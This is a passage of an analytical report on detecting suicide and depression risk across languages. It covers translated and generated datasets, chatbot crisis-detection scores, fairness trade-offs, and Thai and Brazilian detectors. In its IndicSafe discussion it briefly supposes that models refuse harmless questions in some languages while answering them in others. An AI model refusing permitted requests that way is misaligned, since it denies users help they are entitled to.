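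NLLB may handle Spanish particularly poorly. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026) used a smaller NLLB-200 model to translate COVID-19 texts from English into Latin American Spanish. It scored 5.6 on a variant of BLEU, while Aya-101, a multilingual LLM, scored 46.8 on the same texts. The oddly poor match between the Spanish tweets and their back-translations may come from NLLB, or from how both teams ran it, rather than from the tweets.

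### Translating English examples

Zahran and colleagues also translated six English mental-health datasets into Arabic, this time matching the language of the instructions to the language of the posts. Together with a set of medical exam questions, these gave 96 comparisons of balanced accuracy. The models scored higher in English in 51, higher in Arabic in 5, and the same in 40. Without the exam questions, the average advantage of English was about 6%. The models' severity ratings were about equally far from the correct ones in both languages.

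Translated posts are therefore somewhat harder for these LLMs than the English originals, but still usable. The comparison can't show whether performance drops because of the translations or because the models are weaker in Arabic.

The exam questions show why a model's score is a poor test of a translation's quality. GPT-4o mini answered 82% correctly in English, 66% in Google's Arabic version and 50% in a more carefully made Arabic version that people had partly supervised. Zahran and colleagues suspect that the models had already seen the English questions during training, which would explain some of the higher English score but not the difference between the two Arabic versions.

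*The First Multilingual Model For The Detection of Suicide Texts* (Zevallos, Schoene and Ortega, 2024) went further and trained detectors on translations. The researchers started with 2,068 Spanish tweets, 498 of them expressing suicidal thoughts. (Raihan and colleagues used a Spanish dataset from the same source in their tests, though they list 1,068 tweets.) They translated the tweets into Catalan, English, German, Italian and Portuguese with Meta's SeamlessM4T model, then fine-tuned three multilingual models on the results. The best of these, mT5, had an F1 of 0.88 in Spanish and English, 0.86 in German and Catalan, 0.85 in Portuguese and 0.83 in Italian.

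It isn't clear which texts these scores come from. Zevallos and colleagues name a list of 50 suicide-related phrases as their test set, but such a list has no harmless examples and so can't reveal false alarms. A single test of 50 phrases also can't produce an accuracy of 87.9%, because each phrase counts for two percentage points. The scores may instead come from tweets held back from training. In either case, the test contained no posts by German or Italian users, so a high score in German shows at most that a detector trained on machine-translated text can classify other machine-translated text.

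The researchers checked the translations by perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model. A fluent sentence with the wrong meaning can still have low perplexity. The German translations had the worst perplexity of the five and the Portuguese ones had the second best, yet mT5 scored higher in German than in Portuguese.

Anyone who copies this method also has to keep all language versions of a tweet together, in either the training set or the test set.

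### A word list in 200 languages

The 50 phrases come from an English list that researchers drew up in 2015 for finding suicidal tweets. In *Lexicography Saves Lives (LSL)*, Schoene, Ortega and colleagues (2024) used software to translate the list into 200 languages and asked native speakers to judge five of the translations. At least two people without clinical training rated each translation. The last two columns give the share of phrases that raters said occur in their culture at all, and the share they said occur in the context of suicidal thinking.

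| Language | Meaning kept, out of 4 | Fluency, out of 4 | Occurs in the culture | Occurs in suicidal context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 3.74 | 3.60 | 98% | 86% |
| Catalan | 3.68 | 3.60 | 76% | 80% |
| Galician | 3.48 | 3.41 | 96% | 96% |
| German | 3.12 | 2.84 | 84% | 74% |
| Finnish | 2.80 | 2.58 | 68% | 48% |

The raters saw no connection to suicidal thinking in more than half of the Finnish phrases. The languages they checked are European and have a fair amount of digital text, so the lists for many of the other 195 languages are probably worse.

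A correct translation can still be useless for finding posts. The software translated "my suicide letter" as *mein Selbstmordbrief*, which is grammatical, but Germans normally write *Abschiedsbrief* (farewell letter). For "go to sleep forever", the Danish list had a phrase that means going to bed forever. Searching for either translation would find very few posts.

Translating the English list cannot supply expressions it never had, such as *stille træskoene* ("to put down the wooden clogs", meaning to die), which Danish raters added. Translation also keeps the faults of the original. The English list includes "last day" and "time to go", which would match text by holidaymakers and commuters in any language.

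A dataset collected with such a list would leave out people who use the missing expressions. Schoene and colleagues want native speakers to correct the software's output, delete meaningless expressions, and add their own.

### One gas leak, five levels of urgency

After translation, a text can also stop matching its original label. Ticona and Anastasopoulos used an LLM to write 100 short disaster reports in English and NLLB-200 to translate them into 29 languages. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, rated each version on a six-level urgency scale. One report described a major gas leak in a residential area that required immediate evacuation. Llama rated it Critical in English and Indonesian, High in Spanish, Medium in Chinese, Low in Marathi and Not Urgent in Amharic.

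Translation errors explain some of this. The Chinese version describes a leak of 大气, which normally means "the atmosphere". But the Marathi version keeps both the large gas leak and the word for "urgently", so Llama probably misinterpreted a good translation there.

Another report contains a warning that strong winds could cause minor damage and a request for help with loose objects and trees. The Marathi and Amharic versions omit the request. A similar omission in a post about depression could remove the only sentence that mentions suicide. Llama wrongly rated the English version High, so English was not a standard of accuracy here either.

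The reports are about disasters, not mental health, and a 1B model is weak for this task. It gave usable answers for at least 80% of the reports in only 14 of the 30 languages. A current large model would surely do better. The study is still a useful warning against copying English labels onto translated posts and then relying on a small model to read them.

Ticona and Anastasopoulos give thin evidence for their claim that people, unlike Llama, rated urgency consistently across languages. Native speakers of Spanish, Greek, Bengali and Hindi rated the reports, with a different person rating each version. In the printed results, no report that the annotators rated Critical in English kept that rating in translation.

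### Inventing patients

Generated text needs no translation and exposes no real patient's words. *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets* tests the simplest way of producing it in several languages. Xu and Abdullah started from 12 English personas, descriptions of imaginary patients that earlier researchers had validated clinically. Each persona includes symptoms, a life history, a way of speaking and a score on the Beck Depression Inventory.

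Xu and Abdullah made American, Chinese, Bangladeshi and Indian versions of their patient descriptions by changing only the nationality and the language the patient should speak, and left the rest in English. GPT-4o-mini played a therapist and interviewed each patient in English, Mandarin, Bengali or Hindi. Every patient had five short conversations, four about one symptom each and one about all four symptoms.

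Five LLMs then acted as judges. Each judge read the conversations of two patients at a time, without seeing their descriptions, and picked the more depressed patient or declared a tie. Twelve patients form 66 pairs, so each judge made 66 comparisons per language. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, leaving out ties.

| Judge | English | Bengali | Hindi | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
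| GPT-4o-mini | 95% | 92% | 88% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94% | 91% | 83% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 98% | 63% | 67% | 85% |
| Qwen3-8B | 89% | 71% | 73% | 80% |
| Llama3-8B | 84% | 45% | 65% | 76% |

GPT-4o-mini got 63 pairs right in English and 61 in Bengali, a difference too small to be meaningful. Llama3-8B did no better than chance in Bengali. About three-quarters of its Bengali errors were serious ones that confused patients at different levels of severity, compared with four in ten of its English errors.

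Excluding ties inflates the score of a judge that avoids hard cases by calling them ties. DeepSeek-R1-8B's 98% in English is consistent with 55 correct answers, one wrong answer and ten ties. Counting the ties as failures would lower its score to 83%, still well above its 58% in Bengali.

Xu and Abdullah conclude that changing a simulated patient's nationality and language is not enough to produce sound patients in other languages, but their results can't establish that. A judge can fail in Bengali because the conversations don't show how depressed the patients are, or because the judge reads Bengali badly. Either fault would lower the score, and the study has no independent check on either. No clinician or native speaker read the conversations. Xu and Abdullah acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations.

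All the judges read the same conversations, so comparing them helps a little to separate weak judges from weak conversations. Two judges put more than 90% of the Bengali pairs in the right order, so those conversations must contain most of the information needed, and Llama3-8B's failure in Bengali is mainly due to the model itself. Both large judges did slightly worse in Mandarin than in Bengali, even though DeepSeek, a Chinese company, presumably trained its model on plenty of Mandarin. Weaker Mandarin conversations are a plausible cause, but the gap is only four pairs for each judge and could easily be due to chance.

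Bilingual psychiatrists could rank the same patients from the Bengali conversations to show whether the problem is the conversations or the judges that failed. The conversations would be sound if the psychiatrists got about 63 of the 66 pairs right, and flawed if the psychiatrists failed too.

Even perfect scores would mean only that the judges had recovered the level of severity that an English description put into the conversation. The generated Bangladeshi patient has an American patient's symptoms and life history, and may never use the idioms of distress that a real patient in Dhaka would. Nobody in this study trained a detector on the conversations, so the study provides no direct evidence that generated examples can replace real ones.

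### When a shortcut is good enough

Translating users' posts is defensible when the available model is clearly weaker in their language and the text is fairly plain, as in the Korean hospital notes. The developer should first run a few hundred labelled native posts through the detector, both in the original and in translation, and count the at-risk posts it misses in each version. If it misses different posts in each, it could flag a post when either version raises concern, though this would cause more false alarms. Anyone who reviews a flagged translation should also see the original.

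It is reasonable to add translated examples to a small native training set, because a detector can learn something from imperfect data and a native test set will show whether they helped. Translated examples are a bad substitute for the native test set, for the same reason that BSMDD is.

Generated examples are an inexpensive way to find gross failures. If a model cannot tell a severely depressed imaginary patient from a mildly depressed one in Bengali, it is not ready for real patients. But this test is easy, and passing it does not show how many real posts the model would miss. Using generated text for training is harder to justify until someone shows that it improves results on posts by native speakers.

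All of these uses need native speakers to check whether a translation is correct, whether anyone would write it, and what people would write instead. *Mein Selbstmordbrief* would pass a check for correctness alone. Some of the native speakers should be clinicians, who can also check the labels blind. If they check 300 randomly chosen texts and find no changed labels, the true rate of changed labels is probably below 1%, since the upper 95% limit is roughly 3 divided by the number checked.

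The reviewers should come from different regions and age groups, because one educated speaker from the capital can't say how teenagers elsewhere talk about wanting to die. They would help most by labelling a few hundred posts that people originally wrote in the language.

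## Do public chatbots recognise a suicidal crisis in every language?

Public chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude have to detect suicide risk in ordinary conversation, because some users are thinking about suicide and may have come to talk about something else. No published test of this covers every language. The scores that companies publish mostly measure whether a chatbot's reply was safe, and a reply can be safe even when the chatbot has not detected the risk.

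### A reply, a classifier and a banner

Anthropic says it trains Claude to handle these conversations by rewarding appropriate answers. On claude.ai, its public chat service, it also gives Claude a system prompt, which is a set of instructions, before each conversation. Claude is supposed to respond with compassion and point the user towards a helpline, a professional or someone they trust.

A separate, smaller classifier scans the conversation as it happens for moments when the user might need more help, such as possible suicidal ideation. It also flags fiction about suicide. When it flags a conversation, a banner appears with ways to reach a trained person by chat or phone. The helplines come from ThroughLine, which maintains a verified network of services in more than 170 countries.

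Suppose a user in Dhaka asks for help with a job application and adds আর ভালো লাগছে না (*ar bhalo lagche na*), roughly "nothing feels good any more". The user may be tired of job hunting or may be thinking about suicide. Claude could ask which it is, and the classifier could bring up the banner whatever Claude writes. If both treat the remark as a passing complaint, the user gets a good application letter but no question about suicide and no banner.

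Two detectors help most when they make different mistakes. Suppose Claude and the classifier each miss 200 of 1,000 at-risk messages in Bengali. If their mistakes are unrelated, the classifier misses a fifth of the 200 that Claude missed, so both miss only 40. If both models miss the same 200 messages because neither learned a certain idiom, the second detector catches none of them. Two models that learned mostly from English examples could easily share such gaps.

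The classifier's cut-off could also work less well in some languages. An unneeded banner does the user little harm, so a company can set the cut-off low. But if the company chose it using English conversations, and the classifier gives lower scores to equally serious Bengali ones, Bengali speakers will be less likely to see the banner. Anthropic's account doesn't include the classifier's recall or false-alarm rate in any language.

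### Safe replies to risks that go unnoticed

Most of the tests in earlier sections explicitly prompted a model to check a text for depression or suicidal ideation. Chatbot users ask about other things, such as insomnia or a debt, and the model has to detect the risk while responding to the request. A model's F1 on labelled posts may therefore overstate how often it would detect risk in the same words during a conversation.

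Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's capabilities and safety, uses a different measure. Its single-message tests give a "harmless response rate", the share of replies that did not facilitate the harm in question. The application letter in the Dhaka example would count as harmless by that definition, and so would a cheerful reply to someone who had just hinted at suicide, as long as it contained nothing dangerous. Anthropic's graders may be stricter than the definition, because it describes its suicide and self-harm tests more broadly, as measuring whether Claude responds "safely and supportively", but the rate still does not measure how many at-risk users the model recognised.

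A chatbot can also recognise a crisis but reply badly. Anthropic's policy experts found that Opus 5's replies to people at risk were often too long and indirect. It sometimes validated users' fears about seeking help while urging them to seek it. It also speculated about diagnoses more than its predecessor did, although it added that it could not make one. Anthropic revised the system prompt on claude.ai and reports that these problems became less common there.

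Longer test conversations come closer to measuring recognition. In Anthropic's tests, one Claude model plays a user based on a description written by experts, and the tested model has to behave appropriately throughout. Anthropic checks, among other things, whether Claude asks clarifying questions and offers help without being overbearing. Asking users directly whether they are having suicidal thoughts shows recognition more clearly than a harmless reply does, and Anthropic's experts noticed that a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, was more likely to do this than an earlier one.

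### What Anthropic reports about languages

Anthropic's single-message tests cover seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. They don't include Bengali, Thai, Spanish or Portuguese. For suicide and self-harm, the company combines the results from all seven languages into one score. It doesn't say which languages it uses to test longer conversations.

The table shows the results for four models, with Anthropic's margins for the longer conversations. Other companies build Claude into their products through the API, which Anthropic tested without a system prompt.

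| Model | Single messages, API | Single messages, claude.ai | Longer conversations, API | Longer conversations, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.28% | 99.95% | 61% (± 10) | 85% (± 7) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.80% | 99.82% | 63% (± 10) | 90% (± 6) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.28% | 100% | 69% (± 9) | 90% (± 9) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.30% | 100% | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |

All the single-message scores are close to the maximum, but without a system prompt every model behaved inappropriately in about a third of the longer conversations. The margins of error overlap too much to rank the models. A company that builds a Bengali wellbeing app on the API gets this weaker behaviour unless it writes its own safety instructions, as Anthropic urges developers to do.

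Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it adds to its products, such as real-time monitoring, so the scores do not reflect everything that protects a user. The claude.ai columns show the effect of the system prompt but do not measure how often the banner would have appeared.

Anthropic keeps revising its tests, so comparisons with older results can mislead. It earlier reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of longer conversations without a system prompt. The figure for Opus 5 is 69%, but the drop does not show that Claude got worse.

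Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.5, whose *System Card* (2026), published in September, reports mental health results comparable to Opus 5's. Claude Fable 5.2 followed in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### How a pooled score can hide one language

Anthropic gives a margin of error of 0.20 percentage points for Opus 5's score of 99.28%. If that is a 95% margin, the test included about 7,000 replies, of which about 50 were harmful. Anthropic does not report how many of the harmful replies came in each of the seven languages. All the divisions below would produce the same pooled score of about 99.3%.

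| How the 50 failures divide | Replies in the weakest language | Failures there | Its harmless rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 1,000 | 7 | 99.3% |
| 4 in each of six languages, the rest in one | 1,000 | 26 | 97.4% |
| All in one language | 1,000 | 50 | 95.0% |
| All in one language with fewer messages | 250 | 50 | 80.0% |

If a test has equal numbers of messages in seven languages, the failure rate in one language can be up to seven times the pooled rate. It can be even higher if the test has fewer messages in that language. The pooled score alone cannot rule out that Claude fails one in five people who write in Hindi or Arabic, though nothing suggests that it does.

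The results on claude.ai are more informative. If Opus 5 scored 100% across all the messages, it must have scored 100% in each language. If 500 of the messages had been in Arabic, the true failure rate for such messages would probably be below 0.6% (by the rule of dividing 3 by the number checked). This is good evidence that Claude, with its system prompt, seldom gives dangerous replies to plainly worded messages in Arabic or Russian.

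The strength of that evidence depends on how realistic the test messages were. Anthropic has described its single-message tests as synthetic. If the Arabic and Russian messages were translated from English, they contain few of the phrases an Arabic or Russian speaker would choose, the same limitation as in BSMDD, the Bengali dataset made from English posts.

Averaging over subjects can also hide a weakness. *Section 8*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the model an overall harmless rate of 97.84% on harmful requests, but the model failed more than a quarter of the time on requests about illegal and controlled substances. Anthropic found this weakness because it also scored each subject separately.

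The same summary reports only minimal differences between the seven languages. This is encouraging, but the comparison combines harmful requests of every kind, so it could hide a weakness on suicide in one language. Anthropic's later tests cover 16 subjects. If a model scored 8 points lower in Arabic than in English on suicide and equally well on the other 15, its overall Arabic score would be only half a point lower, assuming an equal number of messages on each subject. Finding such a weakness requires a separate score for each subject in each language.

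OpenAI's overall improvement figure for ChatGPT can also hide a lack of progress in languages with few users. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an October 2025 update, made with more than 170 mental health experts, that led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards. Suppose that ChatGPT gave 10,000 such responses before the update, 100 of them in Bengali. If the update removed 80% of the others and none of the Bengali ones, 2,080 would remain. The overall reduction would still be 79%, even though Bengali speakers had gained nothing.

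### What outside tests measured

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, ran a much larger test than Anthropic's test of longer conversations. *Announcing Transluce's Mental Health Evaluation* (2026) describes more than 50,000 simulated conversations between 77 versions of AI models and 157 invented users experiencing suicidal ideation, psychosis or mania. More than 30 clinical experts helped define and check 14 behaviours, which automated judges then scored.

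Newer models did much better than older ones such as GPT-4o when a crisis was obvious. They almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they more often helped users reach human support. They still had trouble with less clear-cut conversations. This could matter for speakers of languages whose idioms of distress a model interprets poorly, because it may treat a crisis that is obvious to a native speaker as ambiguous.

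Transluce also found that, apart from the banners, models were not generally safer in the public apps than through the APIs. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's results, in which the claude.ai system prompt raised Opus 5's score from 69% to 90%, but both can be right. Transluce tested several companies' models on 14 behaviours, and an average over all of them could hide a large improvement in one company's model. Anthropic also graded its own model against its own rules, and the system prompt may address exactly the faults that lose marks under those rules. If Transluce is right about most apps, the banner is the main extra protection that app users get, so it matters a great deal whether the classifier behind it works in Thai.

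*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez et al., 2026) separately tested how well three LLMs identified the type of crisis in a message and how they responded to it. The models were generally reliable when users stated a crisis openly, but they handled indirect signals worse and sometimes offered helplines for the wrong place. The study didn't compare languages, but its result on indirect signals gives reason to expect trouble in languages where people seldom mention suicide directly, or where they describe their distress as headaches and exhaustion.

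*IndicSafe* (2026) does compare languages. It tested LLMs in 12 Indic languages, and the safety judgments agreed across all 12 for only 12.8% of prompts. The number sounds like near-total disagreement, but agreement among 12 languages is a demanding standard. Suppose that in each language the judgment matches the usual one 84.3% of the time, and that the exceptions are unrelated. The chance that all 12 match is then

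0.843¹² = 0.128

so a model could reach this figure by departing from its usual behaviour on about one prompt in six in each language. That is still a lot for a safety test. Some of the disagreement may be overcaution, with a model refusing a harmless question in one language and answering it in another. *IndicSafe* is also a test of safety in general, so the result may not carry over to suicidal crises.

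There appears to be no published test of how public chatbots respond to suicidal crises in Bengali or Thai. For Arabic and Russian, the closest thing to one is Anthropic's pooled single-message scores. The studies by Ma and colleagues and by Xu and Hu tested a related skill, and they suggest that models may miss or underrate risk in languages other than English. A chatbot that underrated a crisis might still give a harmless reply, but with too little urgency. However, neither study tested a chatbot in conversation or used the current models.

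Company tests of longer conversations are too small for a breakdown by language to fill this gap. Opus 5's result of 69% has a margin of error of 9 points, which corresponds to about 100 conversations. Dividing those among seven languages would leave about 14 in each, with a margin of 24 points. A margin of 5 points would take about 330 conversations per language. Transluce ran about 650 for each version of a model, so a large enough test in Bengali is practical.

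The harder part would be making the simulated users realistic, which was also a problem with Xu and Abdullah's invented patients. Native speakers would need to write or correct the messages, and Bengali-speaking clinicians would need to grade a sample of the replies. The graders should record whether the chatbot noticed the risk separately from whether its reply was safe. Suppose that they read 330 conversations and get these results:

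| | Safe reply | Unsafe reply |
|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot noticed the risk** | 240 | 10 |
| **Chatbot did not notice** | 75 | 5 |

The chatbot replied safely in 315 conversations (95%) but detected the risk in only 250 (76%). If a company published only the 95% figure, readers would not learn that the chatbot had missed the risk in about a quarter of conversations.

### A helpline in the right country and language

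After recognising a crisis, a chatbot has to offer help that the user can reach. Anthropic's examples are the 988 Lifeline in the United States and Canada, the Samaritans in Britain and Life Link in Japan. To choose the right service, the chatbot has to know where the user is, and the language of the conversation is a poor guide. A person writing in Bengali may be in Dhaka, Kolkata or London, which have different crisis lines. Arabic is an official language in more than 20 countries, and Lebanon's national line is of little use to someone in Morocco.

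An app can usually estimate a user's country from the internet connection or account settings, but the model may not have this information when it writes a reply. If it names a helpline without looking it up, it relies on training text that is mostly English, so an American number is a likely mistake. The banner might then show the correct number for Bangladesh below a reply that recommends 988, leaving a user in distress to work out which one to call.

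Helpline numbers also go out of date. Anthropic now instructs Claude on claude.ai to direct people with eating disorders to the National Alliance for Eating Disorders, because another American organisation, NEDA, has closed its helpline. A closure in a country with few English-speaking users could go unnoticed for longer, which is a good reason to rely on a verified network such as ThroughLine's.

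The correct country is not always enough, because many people live where most helplines do not speak their language. A Bangladeshi worker in Riyadh may be able to write to a chatbot in Bengali and have no way to explain a crisis to an operator who speaks only Arabic. ThroughLine's coverage of more than 170 countries does not reveal how many of those services answer in Bengali or Thai, or at what hours. Suppose that the classifier flags 90% of at-risk English speakers and 75% of at-risk Bengali speakers, and that the banner leads to a service the person can use in 95% and 60% of those cases. The share who get a usable contact is then

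English: 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.86

Bengali: 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45

In this invented case, perfect recognition in Bengali would raise the second figure only to 0.60, because the remaining failures come from the helplines. A company can check the listed helplines without simulating any conversations, by contacting them in each country and recording which languages they answer in and when they are open.

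## What would fair use of a detector require?

Suppose a company runs the same detector on 100,000 users who write in one language and 100,000 who write in another. In each group, 1,000 people (1%) are at risk, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of the rest, or 4,950 people. It finds 90% of the at-risk people in the first group but only 70% in the second, so it misses 100 people in the first and 300 in the second.

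The company could lower the cut-off in the weaker language until the detector finds 90% of cases there too. Because the detector is less good at telling cases from non-cases in that language, its false-alarm rate might rise to 15%. The company could instead raise the cut-off until a flag is as likely to be right as in the stronger language. The table shows invented results for each choice.

| | At-risk people found | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
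|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger language | 900 | 100 | 4,950 | 0.15 |
| Weaker language, same false-alarm rate | 700 | 300 | 4,950 | 0.12 |
| Weaker language, same recall | 900 | 100 | 14,850 | 0.06 |
| Weaker language, same precision | 620 | 380 | 3,410 | 0.15 |

If the company raises recall in the weaker language to match the stronger one, the detector finds 200 more people but also produces 9,900 more false alarms, or about 50 for each additional person found. The company could also match recall by lowering it to 70% in the stronger language, but the detector would then miss 200 more people without helping anyone in the weaker language.

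### Why the detector cannot be fair in every sense

Each row for the weaker language satisfies one reasonable definition of fairness. With equal recall, a person at risk has the same chance of being found in either language. With equal false-alarm rates, a person who is not at risk has the same chance of an unwanted intervention. With equal precision, a flagged person is equally likely to be at risk in either language, so a clinician can treat all flags alike.

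The three measures depend on each other and on prevalence:

false-alarm rate = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × prevalence ÷ (1 − prevalence)

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out this relation in 2017, in a paper on software that predicts reoffending. If two groups differ in prevalence, a detector cannot have the same precision, recall and false-alarm rate in both, unless it makes no false alarms or finds nobody at risk. Suppose the detector has a recall of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 5% in two languages, but 1% of users are at risk in one and 2% in the other. Precision is then 0.15 in the first and 0.27 in the second. To bring the second down to 0.15 without changing recall, the company would have to raise its false-alarm rate to 10%, which would make no sense because it would double the false alarms without finding any more people at risk.

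If prevalence is the same in both languages, all three can match, but only if the detector performs equally well in both or the company weakens it in one.

When a detector is less accurate in one language, the measure chosen to be equal across languages affects who is harmed. If false-alarm rates or precision are equal, the detector misses more at-risk speakers of that language. If recall is equal, it wrongly flags more speakers who are not at risk, and staff have more flags to answer. If the staff fall behind, people at risk also wait longer for a response.

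Measured recall can also be equal across languages when true recall is not. Suppose 1,000 Bengali speakers are at risk, but the people who labelled the test data recognised only 800 of them. A detector that finds 720 of the 800 and none of the others has a measured recall of 0.90 but a true recall of 0.72. Bucur and colleagues warn of this kind of error, in which a detector systematically misses people whose way of expressing distress does not fit the labelling scheme.

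### What happens after a flag

Whether 50 false alarms for each extra person found are acceptable depends on what the company does with a flag. If the flag brings up a helpline message, 50 people see a message they did not need. If a clinician phones each flagged person for 15 minutes, staff make 12.5 hours of unneeded calls for each extra person found. If the police visit, they needlessly frighten 50 households.

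Clinicians can also make only a limited number of calls. Suppose a team can make 6,000 calls a month in the weaker language. At the original cut-off, the detector flags 5,650 people, and the team can phone all of them, including 700 who are at risk. At the lower cut-off, it flags 15,750. If the team phones 6,000 of those at random, it reaches about 340 people at risk, roughly half as many as before. If it phones those with the highest scores first, it reaches slightly over 700, so the lower cut-off adds almost no one. Equal recall helps the weaker language only if the company also pays for about 10,000 more calls a month.

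Few countries have staff to spare. According to World Health Organization data, Russia has roughly eight psychiatrists per 100,000 people and Bangladesh has fewer than 0.2. For Thailand, *Accuracy and concordance of DMIND AI application* (Hemrungroj, Saengsai and colleagues) gives a figure of 719 psychiatrists, and *Classification and analysis of text transcription from Thai depression assessment tasks* gives about 882. By either count, Thailand has little more than one psychiatrist per 100,000 people, and more than 3,000 people with depression for each psychiatrist.

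Police visits can do harm even when the flag is correct. *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer by Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, reports concerns from people with lived experience and others about "active rescue", in which a service sends emergency responders to someone it believes is in danger. Members of some minorities face a higher risk of police violence, and some people avoid helplines because they fear being held in a psychiatric ward against their will. If users learn that a detector's flag can bring police to their door, some will stop writing about suicide, and the detector will miss them.

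The law may make this worse. Section 309 of Bangladesh's Penal Code, which dates from British rule, punishes attempted suicide with up to a year in prison, so a detector that correctly flags a post about last night's attempt also flags evidence of a crime. India inherited the same section, but the criminal code that took effect there in July 2024 punishes only attempts meant to pressure a public official. The same Bengali post could therefore carry different legal risks in Dhaka and Kolkata if a company passed it to the police.

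Even a clinician's judgement that someone is at high risk only weakly predicts suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that three or four of every hundred people at high risk will kill themselves over the next couple of years. Some clinicians question whether to assign risk levels at all, since people labelled low-risk may act on thoughts they never mentioned, and unnecessary treatment may harm those labelled high-risk. This is a good reason to respond to a flag first with something the person can easily decline, such as a question or an offer of a call.

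### Thailand's DMIND

DMIND, the Detection and Monitoring Intelligence Network for Depression, is a detector that Thai speakers can use on their phones. Chulalongkorn University developed it with Thailand's Department of Mental Health. Momkaew (2022), writing for the university, describes its launch in June 2022 through Mor Prom, a public health app. Users talk to an on-screen psychiatrist called Dr Pordee, and the software gives them a colour code. A psychologist is supposed to contact people with a red code within a day and those with a yellow code within a week.

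The makers wanted to solve a problem at the department's 1323 hotline, where thousands of callers were sometimes waiting and staff could not tell who needed help first. The team also found that methods published abroad did not work on Thai recordings, so it started again with tens of thousands of Thai ones.

In the version that Hemrungroj and colleagues tested, software first turns the user's speech into text. An encoder then separates normal or mild cases from moderate or severe ones. It was trained on tweets in more than 100 languages and fine-tuned on interviews from the app. Transcripts of the moderate or severe cases go to a commercial LLM, which grades them for signs of suicide risk. A case is classed as severe if the transcript shows a past suicide attempt, persistent suicidal thoughts or anything graded higher.

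The researchers recruited 388 people at three Thai hospitals. After each person had used the app, a nurse or psychologist rated them on the Hamilton scale, a standard 17-item interview for depression. Results are available for 387 of them:

| Hamilton rating | DMIND: normal or mild | DMIND: moderate | DMIND: severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal or mild (269) | 160 | 104 | 5 |
| Moderate (70) | 10 | 51 | 9 |
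| Severe (48) | 5 | 30 | 13 |

DMIND found 103 of the 118 people with moderate or severe depression, a recall of 0.87 with a margin of about 6 points. It also flagged 109 people who had neither, so its precision was 0.49. (One passage of the paper swaps the two measures, the same slip that de Oliveira and colleagues made with their Portuguese results.)

The bottom row is more worrying, because DMIND rated only 13 of the 48 severe cases as severe. DMIND's design probably explains much of this. The Hamilton scale adds up many symptoms, including poor sleep and loss of interest, while DMIND's severe rating depends only on signs of suicide risk. Someone who can't get out of bed anymore but has never attempted suicide and seldom thinks about it would be severe on the Hamilton scale and moderate on DMIND. That may be defensible in a tool for ranking suicide risk. But if the service treats a moderate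 result like a yellow code, the 30 severe cases rated moderate could wait a week for a call instead of a day, and the five rated normal or mild might get no call at all.

The test also shows how much a detector's error rates can change with new people. The encoder wrongly flagged 13% of people with normal or mild ratings in records the developers had held back from training, but DMIND wrongly flagged 41% of such people in the hospitals. Recall also rose, from 0.73 to 0.87, so the detector was in effect flagging people much more readily. Hemrungroj and colleagues attribute the false alarms to a deliberately low cut-off, but that doesn't explain why the rate tripled between the two tests.

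The hospital test was probably easier than real use, partly because the groups differed in much besides depression. More than half of the people with normal or mild ratings were government officers, compared with 7 of the 119 people with moderate or severe ratings. About three in ten participants were moderately or severely depressed. If one in ten users of a public app were that depressed, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 0.19, or about four false alarms for every correct flag.

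Hemrungroj and colleagues acknowledge that a hospital sample does not represent the population and that the model may miss culturally specific signs of depression. The sample is too small to check this by region. Only 17 of the people with moderate or severe depression were born in the northeast and 8 in the south, regions where many people grow up speaking something other than standard Thai.

### Brazil's Boamente

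Boamente (Diniz, Fontenele and colleagues, 2022) is a phone keyboard designed for Brazilian patients whose psychologist or psychiatrist advises them to install it. It captures what the patient types in any app and sends each text of two or more words to a server, which checks for words and phrases associated with suicide. If a text contains one, a Portuguese encoder classifies whether the text expresses suicidal ideation. The server then deletes the text, and the clinician sees only the results.

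Diniz and colleagues measured the encoder's recall as 0.95 on tweets, not on text typed by patients. The tweets were the same Portuguese ones that de Oliveira and colleagues later used, minus those on which the psychologists had disagreed.

The word check can also miss suicidal messages, because the encoder never receives those without a listed term. The researchers collected the tweets by searching for suicide-related terms, so their test could not measure how many suicidal messages contain none of them. If 60% of patients' suicidal messages contain a listed term and the encoder detects 95% of those, the recall of the whole system is 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57. A clinician who sees no alerts could be falsely reassured.

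Deleting the texts protects patients' privacy, but it also prevents clinicians from checking why the system flagged someone. *Explorando Métodos de Aprendizado Semi-supervisionado e Inteligência Artificial Generativa* (Cavalcanti Azevedo, 2025) proposes having an LLM write an explanation for each result. Specialists in psychology, linguistics and computer science judged a small Llama model's explanations the clearest. A clear explanation can still be wrong, and a persuasive one might make a clinician less likely to question a mistaken flag.

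No published trial shows that Boamente works with patients. In 2024, De Oliveira and colleagues, whose team included two of the original Boamente researchers, wrote that nobody had validated their newer models in patient monitoring either. They called for follow-up studies before any clinical use.

### Launch now, add human review, or wait?

The shortage of treatment in Thailand is a serious argument for launching a detector early. Momkaew reports that only 28 in every 100 Thai patients with depression had access to treatment, and Bangkok Post's *AI being used to treat mental health patients* puts the share who received proper treatment at a third. A detector that finds most depressed users and refers them to a psychologist could do a lot of good there, even with many false alarms. Waiting for a perfect study would also harm people whom nobody was screening.

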